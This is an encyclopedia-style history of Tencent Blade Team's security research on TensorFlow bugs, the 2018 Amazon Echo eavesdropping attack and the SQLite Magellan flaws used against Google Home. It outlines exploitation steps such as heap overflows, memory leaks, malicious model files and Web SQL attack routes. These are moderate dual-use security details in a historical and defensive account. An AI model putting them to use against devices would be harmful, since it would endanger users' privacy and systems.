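# Tencent Blade Team's attacks on smart speakers, SQLite and TensorFlow

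## The team and its TensorFlow bug reports, 2017–2018

Tencent Blade Team is a security research group at Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging service WeChat. Tencent's Security Platform Department founded it in 2017. By 2019 the team had reported more than 200 security flaws to the makers of the affected products, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Exploring the New World*, the slides for a Black Hat security conference talk by three of its researchers, Qian, Li and Wu. The slides list its fields as mobile devices, cloud virtualization (running many customers' systems on shared machines), blockchain and "AIoT", a trade term for internet-connected devices that use AI. In August 2018, at the DEF CON hacker conference, the team turned one such device, the Amazon Echo smart speaker, into a listening device.

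Some of the work credited to the team was done before the team existed. Hu Po (胡珀), in his slides *IoT + AI + 安全 =？*, from 2018 or later, listed a smart camera deceived at the Chinese hacking contest GeekPwn in 2014 and a drone hijacked in flight there in 2015. Presumably the members did this work before they had a common name. The slides introduce Hu as the team's head, a post that Yang Yong held in December 2017. It is unclear whether the team still publishes. The public security list of TensorFlow, Google's AI software, had more than 200 entries by 2021, but that year's version credited the team with nothing later than 2018.

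### How a file can break a program

Many of the bugs the team found in TensorFlow arose because programmers trusted numbers that an outsider can write. Suppose a program opens picture files that each begin with a number giving the length of the picture data. A normal file might hold 10 bytes of data (one byte can store one letter) and begin with the number 10. An attacker makes a file that also holds 10 bytes of data but begins with the number 1,000. If the programmer forgot to check that number against the file's real size, the program copies the 10 bytes of picture data and the next 990 bytes in memory, which might be meaningless or might contain a password.

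This is an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of the data. It can crash the program or leak the contents of its memory. If the program instead sets aside 10 bytes of working memory and copies 1,000 bytes into it, the surplus overwrites the neighbouring memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, and it is usually more serious, because the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the instructions that the computer will run next, and the attacker chose the data that overwrites it. Both are memory-safety bugs, errors that let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for the data.

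Even a programmer who remembers the check can get it wrong. Computers store numbers in slots of fixed size, and a one-byte slot holds values from 0 to 255. Adding 10 to 250 in such a slot gives 4, because the count restarts at 0 after 255. This is called integer overflow. A check that the total is below 100 then passes, and the program goes on to use the original 250. A null pointer dereference is a simpler error in which the program follows an empty address and normally crashes.

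How serious these bugs are depends on who can supply the file. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it data. Security researchers worry most about remote code execution, in which an attacker runs instructions on someone else's device over a network. On a smart speaker, an attacker would also want root access, which is full control over the operating system. To find a way to get it, they might study the firmware, the software on the device's own chip that makes it run.

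### The announcement of December 2017

TensorFlow is a machine learning framework that developers use to build and run AI models. Google released it for free in 2015. In mid-December 2017, Blade Team announced that it had found a significant flaw in TensorFlow while reviewing the code. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported Yang Yong's explanation that an attacker could probably take control of any robot whose designers had used the flawed component when writing its code, which he called "very scary". Yang said that in an application such as face recognition, an attacker could gain full control of the system, steal the designer's model and invade users' privacy.

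The claims spread quickly, with little technical detail. Dou (2017), in *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform*, added the team's warning that the consequences of a takeover might be "unimaginable" because TensorFlow was already used for speech recognition, computer vision and autonomous driving. The team had sent Google the details and asked it to change the code. Google had not officially responded when WinBuzzer (2017) reported the story on December 18. Neither TechNode nor Dou named the vulnerable component, the kind of bug or the file that would trigger it, so readers could not judge the robot scenario.

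### The seven entries

TensorFlow later published technical details in its list of security advisories. The seven oldest entries all credit "Blade Team of Tencent". The earliest, which has no advisory number, is an out-of-bounds read in version 1.4 and earlier. Such a flaw would be expected to cause a crash or leak data, but the list does not identify the file that triggers it. Version 1.4 was the current release in December 2017, so this is the most likely candidate for the flaw in the announcement, though the press reports are too vague to confirm this.

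Two of the numbered entries, TFSA-2018-001 and TFSA-2018-002, concern the decoding of image files. An image model works on a grid of numbers, so TensorFlow first has to decode the file, and a decoder is the kind of program in the example above. A BMP file triggers TFSA-2018-001. *CVE-2018-21233*, by the security company Wiz, traces the bug to insufficient checks on the sizes in the file's header and on signed integers, which can be negative. A BMP file can legitimately give a negative height, which means that the picture's rows run from the top down. A decoder that calculates carelessly with such values can look for pixels where there are none. Here an integer overflow led to an out-of-bounds read. The worst effect that Spain's cybersecurity institute recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2018-21233* (2020) is possible disclosure of the running program's memory contents. An outsider would benefit only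 if the program returned the decoded picture or something computed from it.

TFSA-2018-002 is a null pointer dereference triggered by a GIF file. Its title in the vulnerability database is alarming ("leads to exploitation"), but the severity rating in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2018-7576* (2019) lists only a loss of availability, meaning a crash, with no loss of confidentiality and no tampering with data. A crash is a nuisance for a service that accepts pictures from strangers, since one bad file could stop it for everyone, but it hardly matters to a researcher working alone with a private set of images.

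The remaining entries involve the files and tools that developers use to store, convert and compile models. TFSA-2018-004 is a clear example. TensorFlow saves the numbers that a model has learned in a checkpoint, so that someone can resume the training later or pass the model on. An accompanying meta file gives the size of a block of data. According to GitHub's *GHSA-mw6v-crh8-8533* (2019), that size can be so large that adding to it overflows a 64-bit integer. The code then uses the result as a position in memory and may read out of bounds, which is the only documented effect.

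TFSA-2018-003 has the worst documented effect of the seven. It affects TOCO, a converter that prepares models for TensorFlow Lite, the version of the framework for phones and other small devices. A malformed TensorFlow Lite model file would make TOCO crash or overflow a buffer, "potentially allowing malicious code to be executed", according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2018-8825* (2019), which classes the code execution as local. The malicious code would run on the computer running the converter, typically a developer's, and only after somebody ran it on the attacker's file.

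The flaw in TFSA-2018-005 was in version 1.1.4 of Snappy, a Google data-compression library. TensorFlow included Snappy as a third-party library and so inherited its bug. The bug was in a call to memcpy, the standard routine for copying a block of memory, which gives unpredictable results if the source and destination overlap. The summary in GCVE's *CVE-2018-7577* (2019) lists the possible effects as a crash or a read from other parts of the program's memory. It doesn't specify a file type, but the danger would come from data that Snappy has to process. Developers can fix a flaw like this by moving to a newer version of the library, but they need to keep track of which version their product includes.

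The last entry, TFSA-2018-006, concerns XLA, a compiler that turns a model into faster machine code. A crafted configuration file passed to XLA causes an invalid memory access, a heap buffer overflow or both. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-10055* (2019), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, again lists a crash or a read from other parts of memory as the effects, but not a takeover.

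Six of these flaws later received a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws. The severity scores attached to such entries, which run from 0 to 10, are a poor guide here. Tenable's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) lists the checkpoint flaw at 9.8, "critical", on the assumption that an attacker needs no help from a user and can read, alter and disable everything. That doesn't fit well with an out-of-bounds read that happens when someone loads a bad file. The public summary calls the bug a "Buffer Overflow" without further detail, and whoever scored it may have assumed the worst. The converter flaw, which might let an attacker run code, has a lower rating because its scorers took into account that a user has to be involved. The BMP flaw got 6.5.

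The CVE catalogue also listed the flaws late. The Snappy and XLA compiler flaws became public on 31 May 2018, but their CVE entries appeared only in April 2019, and the entry for the BMP flaw only in May 2020. TensorFlow had fixed the BMP decoder in version 1.7.0 and the converter, Snappy and compiler problems in 1.7.1, but a company that relied on the catalogue to learn which software to update would have run versions with known flaws for a year or two.

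### The robot claim against the record

These entries don't fully support Yang's scenario. Only the one for the converter flaw lists code execution as a possible effect, and a robot that merely runs a finished model has no reason to run the converter. An attacker might take over the developer's computer and tamper with the robot's software before it ships. That is a real danger, and Yang did speak of people coding a robot, but such an attack would take several further steps, none of which the advisories describe. The dates also fit poorly, because Fluid Attacks lists the converter flaw from version 1.5.0 onward, and that version was not yet out in December 2017.

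The warnings about theft and privacy are better supported. A program running a model holds the model in memory, often along with a user's data, so an out-of-bounds read could expose parts of either. A face-recognition service that accepted BMP files from the public could plausibly have leaked data this way, but a leak falls short of the full control Yang had spoken of. A skilled attacker can sometimes do more than an advisory suggests, for instance by using a leak to learn the memory layout before trying an overflow, but the published entries describe no such combination for TensorFlow. Hu nevertheless repeated the broad claim in the later slides, writing that several serious TensorFlow flaws "might" let hackers control AI systems directly.

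All seven flaws are ordinary coding errors in software that handles models, and are unrelated to how a model reasons or what it has learned. Programmers have made the same kinds of error in picture viewers and compression tools for decades. Hu's slides distinguish these flaws from attacks on the algorithm itself, such as small changes to pictures of traffic signs that cut a leading sign-recognition network's accuracy from 99% to 50% but did not trouble human viewers. In that attack, the software works as its programmers intended, but the model gives the wrong answer. The BMP flaw causes damage while TensorFlow is still unpacking the picture, so the model need not give any answer. *AISecMatrix*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, also lists attacks on frameworks and their libraries separately from misleading inputs. Programmers can fix a missing length check with a short correction and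 an update, but they cannot repair a misled model that way.

### Google's position: models are programs

Google's general response to dangerous model files is a security policy for TensorFlow, whose central point is that models are programs. A TensorFlow model consists of a graph (a list of operations and the connections between them) and the learned numbers that the operations use. Some operations multiply matrices, but others can read and write files, send data over a network or start other programs, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. Opening a stranger's model is therefore much like running a stranger's software. In an early version of the policy, TensorFlow's developers wrote that "TensorFlow itself is not a sandbox" and advised users always to run untrusted models inside one. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can do if an attacker takes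 it over.

The developers gave an example of how a checkpoint can be dangerous even though it is mostly numbers. If a graph has a safe branch and an unsafe one, and a number stored in the checkpoint decides which one runs, whoever supplies the checkpoint can choose the branch without changing the graph.

The date of first publication is uncertain. The early version includes an encryption key for confidential bug reports. The key was created on 26 January 2018, about six weeks after Blade Team's announcement, so this version cannot be older than the key. The team's report may have prompted Google to set up the reporting procedure, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

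Google has narrowed what it accepts as a TensorFlow vulnerability. The early policy counted any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or exit uncleanly, which would include all seven of the team's finds. The current policy counts only bugs in uses that the developers have described as safe. Those uses include opening untrusted BMP and GIF images, so the two image flaws would still qualify. They do not include loading untrusted models or checkpoints, so the checkpoint flaw, and probably the converter flaw, would now be considered the user's responsibility.

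The policy makes sense because, if a model may open files by design, fixing a memory-safety bug in the code that loads it does not make a malicious model safe. But it leaves a lot to the user, meaning the developer or company that runs TensorFlow, since the buyer of a finished device cannot sandbox its software. The developer has to decide which models to trust, build the sandbox, and keep customers who share a server from reaching each other's data. There is also no reliable way to inspect a model first. *My model is malware to you*, a 2025 research paper, describes attacks that use only intended functions of TensorFlow 2.15.0 and require no coding error. The researchers found 1,083 functions that could persist inside a saved model and used 20 of them to leak files, expose a machine's network address, run arbitrary code and open a command shell. In their tests, neither the model-sharing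 sites Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub nor the scanning tool ModelScan detected any of the attacks.

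## The Amazon Echo attack at DEF CON, August 2018

An Amazon Echo gives an attacker fewer openings than TensorFlow because most of its AI runs in Amazon's data centres. The device itself is mainly a set of microphones, a loudspeaker and a network connection. It listens constantly for a wake word, "Alexa" by default, and sends audio to Amazon only after detecting that word, according to *Security Analysis of the Amazon Echo*, a student project at MIT. Amazon's servers then work out what the user said and send back an answer for the speaker to play.

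The standard Echo has a small attack surface. It has no screen, and nobody uses it to open email attachments or a stranger's pictures. It mostly connects out to Amazon rather than accepting connections from outsiders. The remaining routes for an attacker are the sounds that reach the microphones, the link to Amazon, the voice apps that other companies write for Alexa, other devices on the same home network, and the electronics inside the case.

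Amazon had protected these openings too, with defences listed in Asia Times' *Tencent’s security team easily hacks Amazon Echo*. Network traffic is encrypted and authenticated, which keeps eavesdroppers from reading it and impostors from joining in. Firewalls block connections that the device has no reason to accept. SELinux, a security system for Linux, limits what each program may do, so an attacker who takes over one program does not automatically control the rest of the device. The attack took months of work, according to Lilly's *Hackers Turn Amazon Echo AI Speakers Into Covert Spying Machines*, so the word "easily" in the Asia Times headline doesn't fit.

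### Earlier attacks on the Echo

Other researchers had already made Echos eavesdrop. In *Alexa, are you listening?*, Barnes (2017) described an attack that required physical access to the victim's own speaker. The 2015 and 2016 models had electrical contacts for testing under the rubber base, and could start up from a memory card connected to them. Barnes used this to gain root access and install malware that streamed live sound from the microphones, with no visible sign of tampering. The malware could not override the mute button, which cuts off the microphones in hardware. Amazon changed the wiring in the 2017 edition, but Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Hackers Can Turn Some Amazon Echo Models Into Bugging Devices* that no software update could fix the older units.

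The security company Checkmarx needed no hardware for its attack of April 2018. *Amazon Echo Alexa Leveraged as a Silent Eavesdropper* describes a skill, Amazon's name for a voice app, that worked as a calculator but kept listening after it had given the answer. It logged what people nearby said until about 16 seconds passed in silence. The skill's developer received a text transcript but no audio, and the skill could listen only after somebody had opened the calculator. Like the malicious TensorFlow models of 2025, it used functions that the designers had deliberately provided.

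Amazon fixed the problem on 10 April, according to Checkmarx's *Researchers Hacked Amazon’s Alexa to Spy On Users, Again*. NVD's *CVE-2018-11567*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 27 April as the cut-off date. The entry is labelled "disputed" and quotes Amazon's reply that it now detects such skills and rejects or suppresses them.

### The altered Echo

Wu HuiYu and Qian Wenxiang of Blade Team combined hardware work with flaws in Amazon's website and in the speaker's software. They started with their own Echo. Engadget reported that they removed the flash chip that stores its firmware, modified the firmware to get root access, and soldered the chip back onto the circuit board.

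They needed root access for two reasons. An ordinary Echo runs only Amazon's software and gives its owner almost no view of what happens inside. With full control, the researchers could watch the programs run and look for mistakes in them. Wu and Qian (2018) recommended the method for this purpose in *Breaking Smart Speakers*, the abstract of their DEF CON talk. The researchers could also make the speaker send messages that Amazon's software would never send. A laptop can send odd messages too, but a genuine Echo probably still held the secret keys that identify it as one.

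Removing the memory chip is the laborious way to extract firmware. In *Breaking all the things*, Vasile, Oswald and Chothia (2019) surveyed 24 products, including doorbells, alarms and an insulin pump. They found that researchers could extract firmware from 11 through a simple debugging connection and from seven by reading the memory chip directly. Researchers can often read the chip while it is on the board, as Vasile and colleagues did with an Echo Plus, and need to remove it only when that fails. Wu and Qian's talk covered chips whose contacts are all on the underside, where they are hard to reach while the chip is on the board.

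Changing the firmware is harder than reading it, at least on the Echo Plus. Each stage of its start-up checks a digital signature on the next, and the first stage is in read-only memory. When Vasile and colleagues altered the core of the operating system, the speaker would not start. They could change the part of the memory that holds ordinary system programs, because it had no signature, but SELinux stopped the program they added from running. They did not get root access, but they credited the DEF CON researchers, including a third, Li Yuxiang, with getting it on this model. Lilly says the speaker attacked was a second-generation Echo, so the DEF CON team may have altered one kind of Echo and attacked another.

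Vasile and colleagues recommended that manufacturers add a cryptographic check of the file system and encrypt the firmware if the processor allows it. They were more doubtful about making chips hard to reach. For example, a manufacturer can cover the circuit board in epoxy resin, but heat or chemicals will remove it. They also cited an argument that such obstacles rarely deter criminals but hinder well-meaning researchers. The Echo is a fair example, since Blade Team had to open one before it could report the flaws to Amazon.

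### From the altered Echo to the victim's

Root access on their own Echo gave Wu and Qian no power over anyone else's. Their next step was to link the altered speaker to the victim's Amazon account, according to MyBroadband's *Amazon Echo turned into listening bug through complex hack*. They did this through Alexa's web interface, which had three kinds of flaw:

- **Address redirection.** A link starts with a trustworthy address, but the site forwards the visitor to another address that the attacker chose.
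- **Cross-site scripting.** A site puts an outsider's text into one of its pages without checking it. If the text contains program code, the visitor's browser runs it as if the site's owner had written it.
- **Weakened encryption.** An attacker gets the browser to use an unencrypted connection, which other people on the same network can read or alter.

The press reports do not explain how Wu and Qian combined these flaws. Attackers often use cross-site scripting to steal a cookie, the small piece of data by which a website recognises a logged-in user, which lets them act as that user. Wu and Qian may have done something similar. *Breaking Smart Speaker*, a German library's archive page for the recording of the talk, has "cookie" among its automatically generated subject tags. This is weak evidence, because the tags are crude (the software tagged "root" as the mathematical term). Qian was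 already familiar with web flaws, having published a book on browser security.

The link to the victim's account mattered because of how Echos authenticate each other. Echos in the same home can play music together, and they presumably accept instructions for this only from speakers on the same account. They would have rejected a stranger's Echo, but once Wu and Qian had linked theirs to the account, it would have looked like another speaker the victim had bought. Tom's Guide's *Hackers Expose Scary Amazon Echo Vulnerability* also describes the link but attributes it to the altered firmware, although the flaws were in Amazon's web pages.

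The altered Echo also had to be on the same Wi-Fi network as its target. From there it attacked the Whole Home Audio Daemon, a background program that Echos use to communicate with each other. Speakers need to accept messages from each other to play the same song in time, so this program made each Echo reachable from others on the network. MobileSyrup's *Security researchers found a way to turn Amazon Echo speakers into a spy* explained that a flaw in the program let the altered Echo take over the untouched one.

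The type of flaw is less clear. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent security team found a way to eavesdrop through an Amazon Echo* adds only that the flaw was in the software speakers use to communicate with each other. The automatic tags for the later part of the recording include integers, buffer overflows and information leaks, which suggests a memory-safety bug, perhaps a heap buffer overflow combined with an information leak.

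After the takeover, Wu and Qian could record silently through the victim's speaker, send the recordings to a remote server and play any sound they liked. Lilly wrote that they had only intercepted the microphone, but Engadget and MobileSyrup reported full control. The abstract supports the wider claim, since Wu and Qian promised to show root access on some speakers and control of a speaker's speech, and neither is possible with access to the microphone alone.

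### How remote the attack was

Wu and Qian called their work a "remote attack", which is accurate in that they never had to touch the victim's speaker and could send the recordings anywhere. But the altered Echo had to be on the victim's Wi-Fi, so a stranger in another country could not simply have picked an Echo and listened in. The usual scoring system for security flaws classes attacks from the same local network as "adjacent", which describes the final step better than "remote".

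MobileSyrup lists three ways an attacker could have got onto the network: guessing the password by brute force, choosing a place such as a hotel or school where many people share a network, and tricking the victim into setting up the altered Echo at home. The third would have worked from a distance, but it would also have made much of the attack unnecessary. The victim would already have a bugged speaker at home, and the remaining steps would only add the other speakers. Vasile and colleagues described a simpler version, in which someone tampers with an Echo and sells it online.

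Barnes worried about speakers in hotel rooms in 2017, because any guest or cleaner could get at them. Engadget also saw hotels as the most useful setting for Blade Team's attack, since a hacker could expect to find Echos there and linger without attracting attention. But a speaker in a hotel room would probably be registered to the hotel, so the attacker would have had to use the web flaws against the hotel's account. Some hotels also prevent guests' devices from contacting each other over the Wi-Fi, which could have blocked the final step.

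Amazon stressed another limit, saying in a statement quoted by MobileSyrup that an attacker would have needed "physical access to a device" and the ability to modify its hardware. This is true, but the device was the attacker's own Echo, which anyone could buy, whereas Barnes had needed the victim's. The soldering took skill, but an attacker would have had to do it only once and could then have carried the altered speaker from one network to the next.

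The need for more than one flaw was probably a stronger protection. The attack relied on flaws in both the web interface and the audio program, so Amazon could have stopped it by fixing either. Engadget judged a real attack unlikely, which seems right for ordinary households, but someone with a particular target and several months to work on it might have thought it worth attempting.

### Disclosure, and the Xiaomi speaker

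Blade Team gave Amazon all the details in May 2018, and Amazon had fixed the flaws by July, according to Asia Times. The speakers received an automatic security update, and by the time Wu and Qian gave their talk on 12 August, the attack no longer worked on an updated Echo. Barnes's finding had been much harder for Amazon to deal with, because the fault was in the wiring of speakers that people already owned. In Blade Team's attack, an altered Echo could endanger other speakers only through the flaws in the website and the audio program, so Amazon could protect customers by fixing those flaws, without having to stop people from altering their own Echos.

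The talk probably covered another speaker besides the Echo. In their abstract, Wu and Qian promised attacks on "some of the most popular smart speakers" but did not name the models. The other speaker was most likely made by Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, because Hu wrote that the team had helped both Amazon and Xiaomi find and fix several serious flaws in their AI speakers. Hu's slides do not describe the flaws or give the model, and Engadget, Asia Times and MobileSyrup covered only the Echo. The automatic tags for the part of the recording before the discussion of flash chips include passwords, authentication and cloud messaging. These may refer to the Xiaomi attack, but they do not show whether it also required the attacker to be on the victim's Wi-Fi. The abstract mentions Google's speakers only as an example of how popular such devices had become. The team's attack on the Google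 Home used different flaws, in the SQLite database.

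## Magellan and the Google Home attack, 2018–2019

The team attacked the Google Home through flaws in SQLite, a free database program that Richard Hipp created in 2000. Many databases run on their own server, but SQLite is a library that developers build into their product, and it keeps a whole database in a single file, as Naked Security explained when the flaws became public. This suits phones and household devices, which have to store messages or settings but have nobody to maintain a server. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* lists every Android device, iPhone, Mac and Windows 10 machine as containing SQLite, along with most television sets. SQLite's developers estimate in *Most Widely Deployed and Used Database Engine* that more than a trillion SQLite databases are in use.

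Qian and colleagues explained their choice of SQLite by writing that third-party libraries "are always sweet", since almost every device has them. A bug in one library can appear in thousands of products, as the Snappy bug did in TensorFlow.

Programs control SQLite with commands in SQL, a language for creating, filling and searching tables. Normally a program's own developers write these commands. Chrome was an exception because of Web SQL, a feature from 2009 that let a website store data on the visitor's computer. Google's *Deprecating and removing Web SQL* shows that code in the page passed SQL commands to the browser as text, and SQLite carried them out. Any website could therefore give commands to SQLite inside the visitor's browser. Work on the proposed web standard ended in November 2010, and Mozilla never built the feature into Firefox, but Chrome kept it.

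### Shadow tables

The team found the flaws partly by accident. They had started with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and records which ones crash it. They modified a fuzzer from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It produced many crashes, but all were null pointer dereferences that looked harmless. *Breaking Google Home* (2019), a DEF CON talk by Qian Wenxiang, Li Yuxiang and Wu HuiYu, reports that Qian, while investigating one crash, entered three commands that each create a table and was surprised to find six tables in the database.

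The extra tables, called shadow tables, belonged to FTS3, SQLite's module for searching text. FTS3 uses them to store an index of which documents contain each word, so it can find a word without reading every document. In 2018 shadow tables behaved like any other table, so anyone who could send SQL commands could also overwrite the index.

The index is tightly packed data in which a number often gives the length of the item that follows. SQLite had written those numbers itself, and the code that read them back did not check them. A web page could replace them with false ones. The picture-file example had the same flaw, an unchecked length, but here the false length was in the program's own database.

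### The three flaws

The team named three memory-safety bugs in FTS3 Magellan. The most useful to an attacker was CVE-2018-20346, which arises when SQLite merges parts of an index. SQLite copies a list of documents into a new block of memory and takes the list's length from the index. If that length is false and exceeds the size of the block, the copy overflows the heap buffer. If it fits the block but exceeds the real list, SQLite copies neighbouring memory into the index, where an attacker can read it with an ordinary query. *Breaking Google Home* reports that the tables took careful work to set up, but that the flaw then behaved predictably.

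CVE-2018-20506 arises when SQLite searches the index for a word. To save space, FTS3 doesn't store every word in full. If "speaker" comes after "speak", the index can record that the first five letters repeat and that two new letters, "er", follow. SQLite adds the two lengths, 5 and 2, to work out how much memory the whole word needs.

SQLite stores the total of the two lengths as a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Suppose an attacker changes the lengths to 1 and 2,147,483,647. The true total is one more than the maximum, so the stored value wraps around to −2,147,483,648. If SQLite has set aside 5 bytes, it compares the negative total with 5, concludes that the word fits, and doesn't request more memory. It then tries to copy more than two billion bytes into the 5-byte space.

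Another check should have caught this by testing whether the new letters run past the end of the index. On a 32-bit processor, that check can fail because adding so large a number to a memory address makes the address wrap round too. The team still considered the flaw hard to exploit, perhaps partly because copying two billion bytes would normally crash a program before an attacker gained anything.

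CVE-2018-20505 combines the other two. A false length first sends the program past the end of the index, and the faulty addition can then wrap and cause an overflow. If it doesn't wrap, the program leaks memory instead.

The team found similar arithmetic mistakes in curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, and named them Dias. Both were in the code for NTLM, a login method, and let a malicious server attack a program that connected to it. CVE-2018-16890 could leak up to 64 kilobytes of the program's memory per request. CVE-2019-3822 could overflow the memory where a running function keeps its variables, possibly allowing remote code execution. Qian and colleagues reported them on 31 December 2018, and curl's developers released the fixes on 6 February 2019.

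### From a web page to the speaker

After the Echo attack, the team turned to the best-selling Google Home model, the Mini. They found no debugging connection, so they removed the memory chip with a heat gun and built an adapter to read it. They also found that they could get the firmware more easily by imitating the speaker's request for an update. The attack itself did not require modifying the speaker.

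The firmware showed that the speaker's main program was largely Chrome, even though the device had no screen. The speaker's browser received new versions a little later than Chrome did. It was there for Google Cast, which lets a phone or computer play music and video on another device. A developer who registers a Cast app gives Google the address of a web page, and the speaker loads that page when somebody starts the app. According to *Breaking Google Home*, Google did not vet the pages, so a Cast app could be any page, and its developer could change the page later.

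The researchers described three ways to make a speaker load a malicious page:

- An attacker on the same Wi-Fi could send the speaker a request to start the app.
- A victim at home could open the attacker's website in Chrome, and the website could start the app on the speaker.
- An attacker elsewhere on the internet could reach the speaker directly if the home router forwarded outside connections to it, which some routers do automatically at a device's request.

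The second of these improves on the Echo attack, which required the attacker to get a doctored speaker onto the victim's network. In this attack, the victim's own computer passed on the request. The researchers said that this "may" need no action from the victim beyond opening the website.

The team also praised the speaker's defences as worth learning from. Like the Echo Plus, the speaker had secure boot, which checks signatures during start-up, and the team found no built-in way to unlock it. Unlike the Echo Plus, it also verified its system files. These measures stopped an attacker from installing altered firmware, but not from exploiting a bug in the genuine firmware. To guard against that, the speaker loaded programs at unpredictable places in memory, blocked data from running as instructions, and kept the browser in a sandbox.

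The team got past the first two defences. One page used CVE-2018-20346 to leak memory, which revealed where the program was located. A second page used the same flaw to overwrite an address that the search module would later follow, redirecting the program to fragments of its own code that the team had chosen. The ban on running data did not stop these fragments because they were already valid instructions. The researchers then ran their own code and, as proof, changed the browser's name, which a page can normally only read, to a row of As.

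The researchers demonstrated remote code execution only in the renderer, the part of a browser that displays web pages. The talk lists the sandbox among the defences but describes no escape from it, and shows no root access or use of the microphone. To eavesdrop, an attacker would presumably have needed at least one more flaw to get out of the sandbox. The title *Breaking Google Home* therefore somewhat overstates the result. The researchers could reach this speaker from much further away than the Echo, but they showed far less control over it.

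### The fixes

Qian reported the flaws to Google on 1 November 2018 and the team told SQLite's developers two days later. Hipp responded quickly. SQLite's *Check-in af3f29d493* (2018) records that he added the first version of a new protective setting on 3 November, the day of the report. The rest of the timeline comes mainly from Qian and colleagues:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2018 | SQLite 3.25.3 fixes the flaws |
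| 28 November | Chromium's developers add the fix to their code |
| 1 December | SQLite 3.26.0 adds the protective setting |
| 3 December | Chrome 71.0.3578.80 comes out |
| 14 December | Blade Team announces Magellan |
| 20 December | Google awards $10,337 |
| 21 December | The three flaws receive CVE numbers |

Some accounts date the Chrome release to 4 December. The dates probably differ because Govind's *Beta Channel Update for Desktop* (2018) announced this version for Chrome's test users on the 3rd, while Tenable's *Magellan* (2018) gives the 4th for the general release. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2018) rated the flaws "High" and listed the reward under "Multiple issues in SQLite via WebSQL". The team's timeline gives no date for the Google Home update.

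SQLite is open source, so its fix was public for about four weeks before Chrome users received it, during which anyone could have looked for the bugs by comparing the old code with the new. Tenable wrote that within hours of the December announcement, an app developer had published a demonstration that crashed Chrome 70. SecurityWeek's *Code Execution Flaw in SQLite Affects Chrome, Other Software* traced the demonstration to the patches and reported no sign of malicious attacks. Blade Team withheld the technical details until the following August. It advised Apple, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft on protecting their products, and asked China's national computer emergency centre to urge manufacturers to switch off FTS3 or Web SQL if they didn't need them.

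When a developer turns on the new setting, called "defensive", ordinary SQL commands can read shadow tables but cannot change them, so an attacker can no longer plant false lengths that way. SQLite's developers say that the search code should handle a corrupted index anyway, and present the setting as protection against undiscovered bugs. They left it off by default because some existing software, including SQLite's own tool for exporting a database, legitimately writes to shadow tables. Chrome's developers turned it on. In June 2026, SQLite's developers fixed a heap buffer overflow in the newer search module FTS5 that can be exploited only where the setting is off.

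### How many programs were at risk

Blade Team made the danger sound almost universal, writing in an advisory quoted by Silicon UK that any device or software that uses SQLite or Chromium "will be affected". Packt Hub's headline, *An SQLite Magellan RCE vulnerability exposes billions of apps*, fit that description.

Hipp immediately called the reports "greatly exaggerated" and told Naked Security that Tencent was "highly motivated to spin this as a huge finding". He did not dispute that the attack worked, but said it required a program with FTS3 switched on and the ability to run any SQL command in it. A phone app that stores notes in SQLite, for example, is not meant to let strangers send it SQL commands. If it lets them by mistake, it already has a separate, serious flaw known as SQL injection.

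On a page about reported flaws, last updated in August 2026, SQLite's developers write that every past vulnerability in SQLite required an attacker either to run SQL commands or to get a program to open a malicious database file, and that few real programs allow either. Chrome and Safari were the only programs they knew of that deliberately ran SQL commands from anonymous sources, and both did so inside a sandbox. The developers also argue that many CVE entries describe no real danger. Someone who can already run SQL commands can freeze a program with a valid but endless query, so a bug that merely crashes it gives them no new power.

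Other developers' findings support Hipp on the number of programs affected. Red Hat's *Multiple remote code execution flaws in sqlite (Magellan)* found that the SQLite package in its main Linux versions was unaffected and that Firefox, which uses SQLite only for internal records such as browsing history, should not be remotely exploitable. Electron is a framework for building desktop apps with Chromium, and its *SQLite Vulnerability Fix* reported that only apps using Web SQL were affected. By August 2019, Blade Team had narrowed its own claim in its Black Hat slides to Chromium-based browsers, Android apps that display web pages with Google's WebView component, and smart devices that run Chrome or Chromium.

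Even so, the exception was large. Chrome's users had no reason to know that a website could send commands to a database inside their browser, and opening a page was enough to expose them. Beyond causing a crash, Magellan let a web page run code that Chrome would never have allowed. Hipp's advice that everyone else was "not at risk" left out malicious database files, which his own project's page listed as a second route of attack. He admitted that FTS3, the search module, had been tested less than the core of SQLite. Google's automated fuzzing service had covered the core but not FTS3, and he promised to add it.

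### Magellan 2.0 and the end of Web SQL

Web SQL remained vulnerable despite the defensive setting. On 16 November 2019 the team reported to Google and SQLite five more flaws that Qian had found. Tenable (2019) said they could leak memory, cause crashes or allow remote code execution, and a web page could again reach them through Web SQL in Chrome. Google fixed them in Chrome 79 on 10 December, and the team announced them as Magellan 2.0 on 23 December. The team had seen no attacks and withheld the details under its policy of waiting at least 90 days after a report.

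Google eventually removed Web SQL. Ishii (2023) argued in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove Web SQL* that SQLite "was not designed to run untrusted SQL statements", which Web SQL required it to do, and cited Magellan 2.0 as an example of the resulting vulnerabilities. Chrome's developers had updated their copy of SQLite 11 times in 2022 alone. The abandoned standard also caused difficulty because it tied Web SQL to the behaviour of the old SQLite 3.6.19, while security required the newest version.

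Few websites needed Web SQL. About 0.34% of page loads still used it, but Google's analysis found that most of these sites used it to recognise returning visitors or detect private browsing, not to store data. Sites that did need a database could switch to a version of SQLite that runs as part of the web page, so the browser no longer had to pass untrusted commands to its own copy.

Chrome 119 disabled Web SQL by default on 31 October 2023, according to Google's *Web SQL deprecation timeline updated*. Websites and companies that needed more time could keep it through version 123, in March 2024. Safari's engine had dropped the feature in 2019, so the current versions of Chrome and Safari, the two exceptions on the SQLite developers' page, no longer accept SQL commands from websites. Google did not begin removing Web SQL from WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages, until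 version 133, in early 2025.

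## Later attacks on home devices and AI frameworks, 2019–2026

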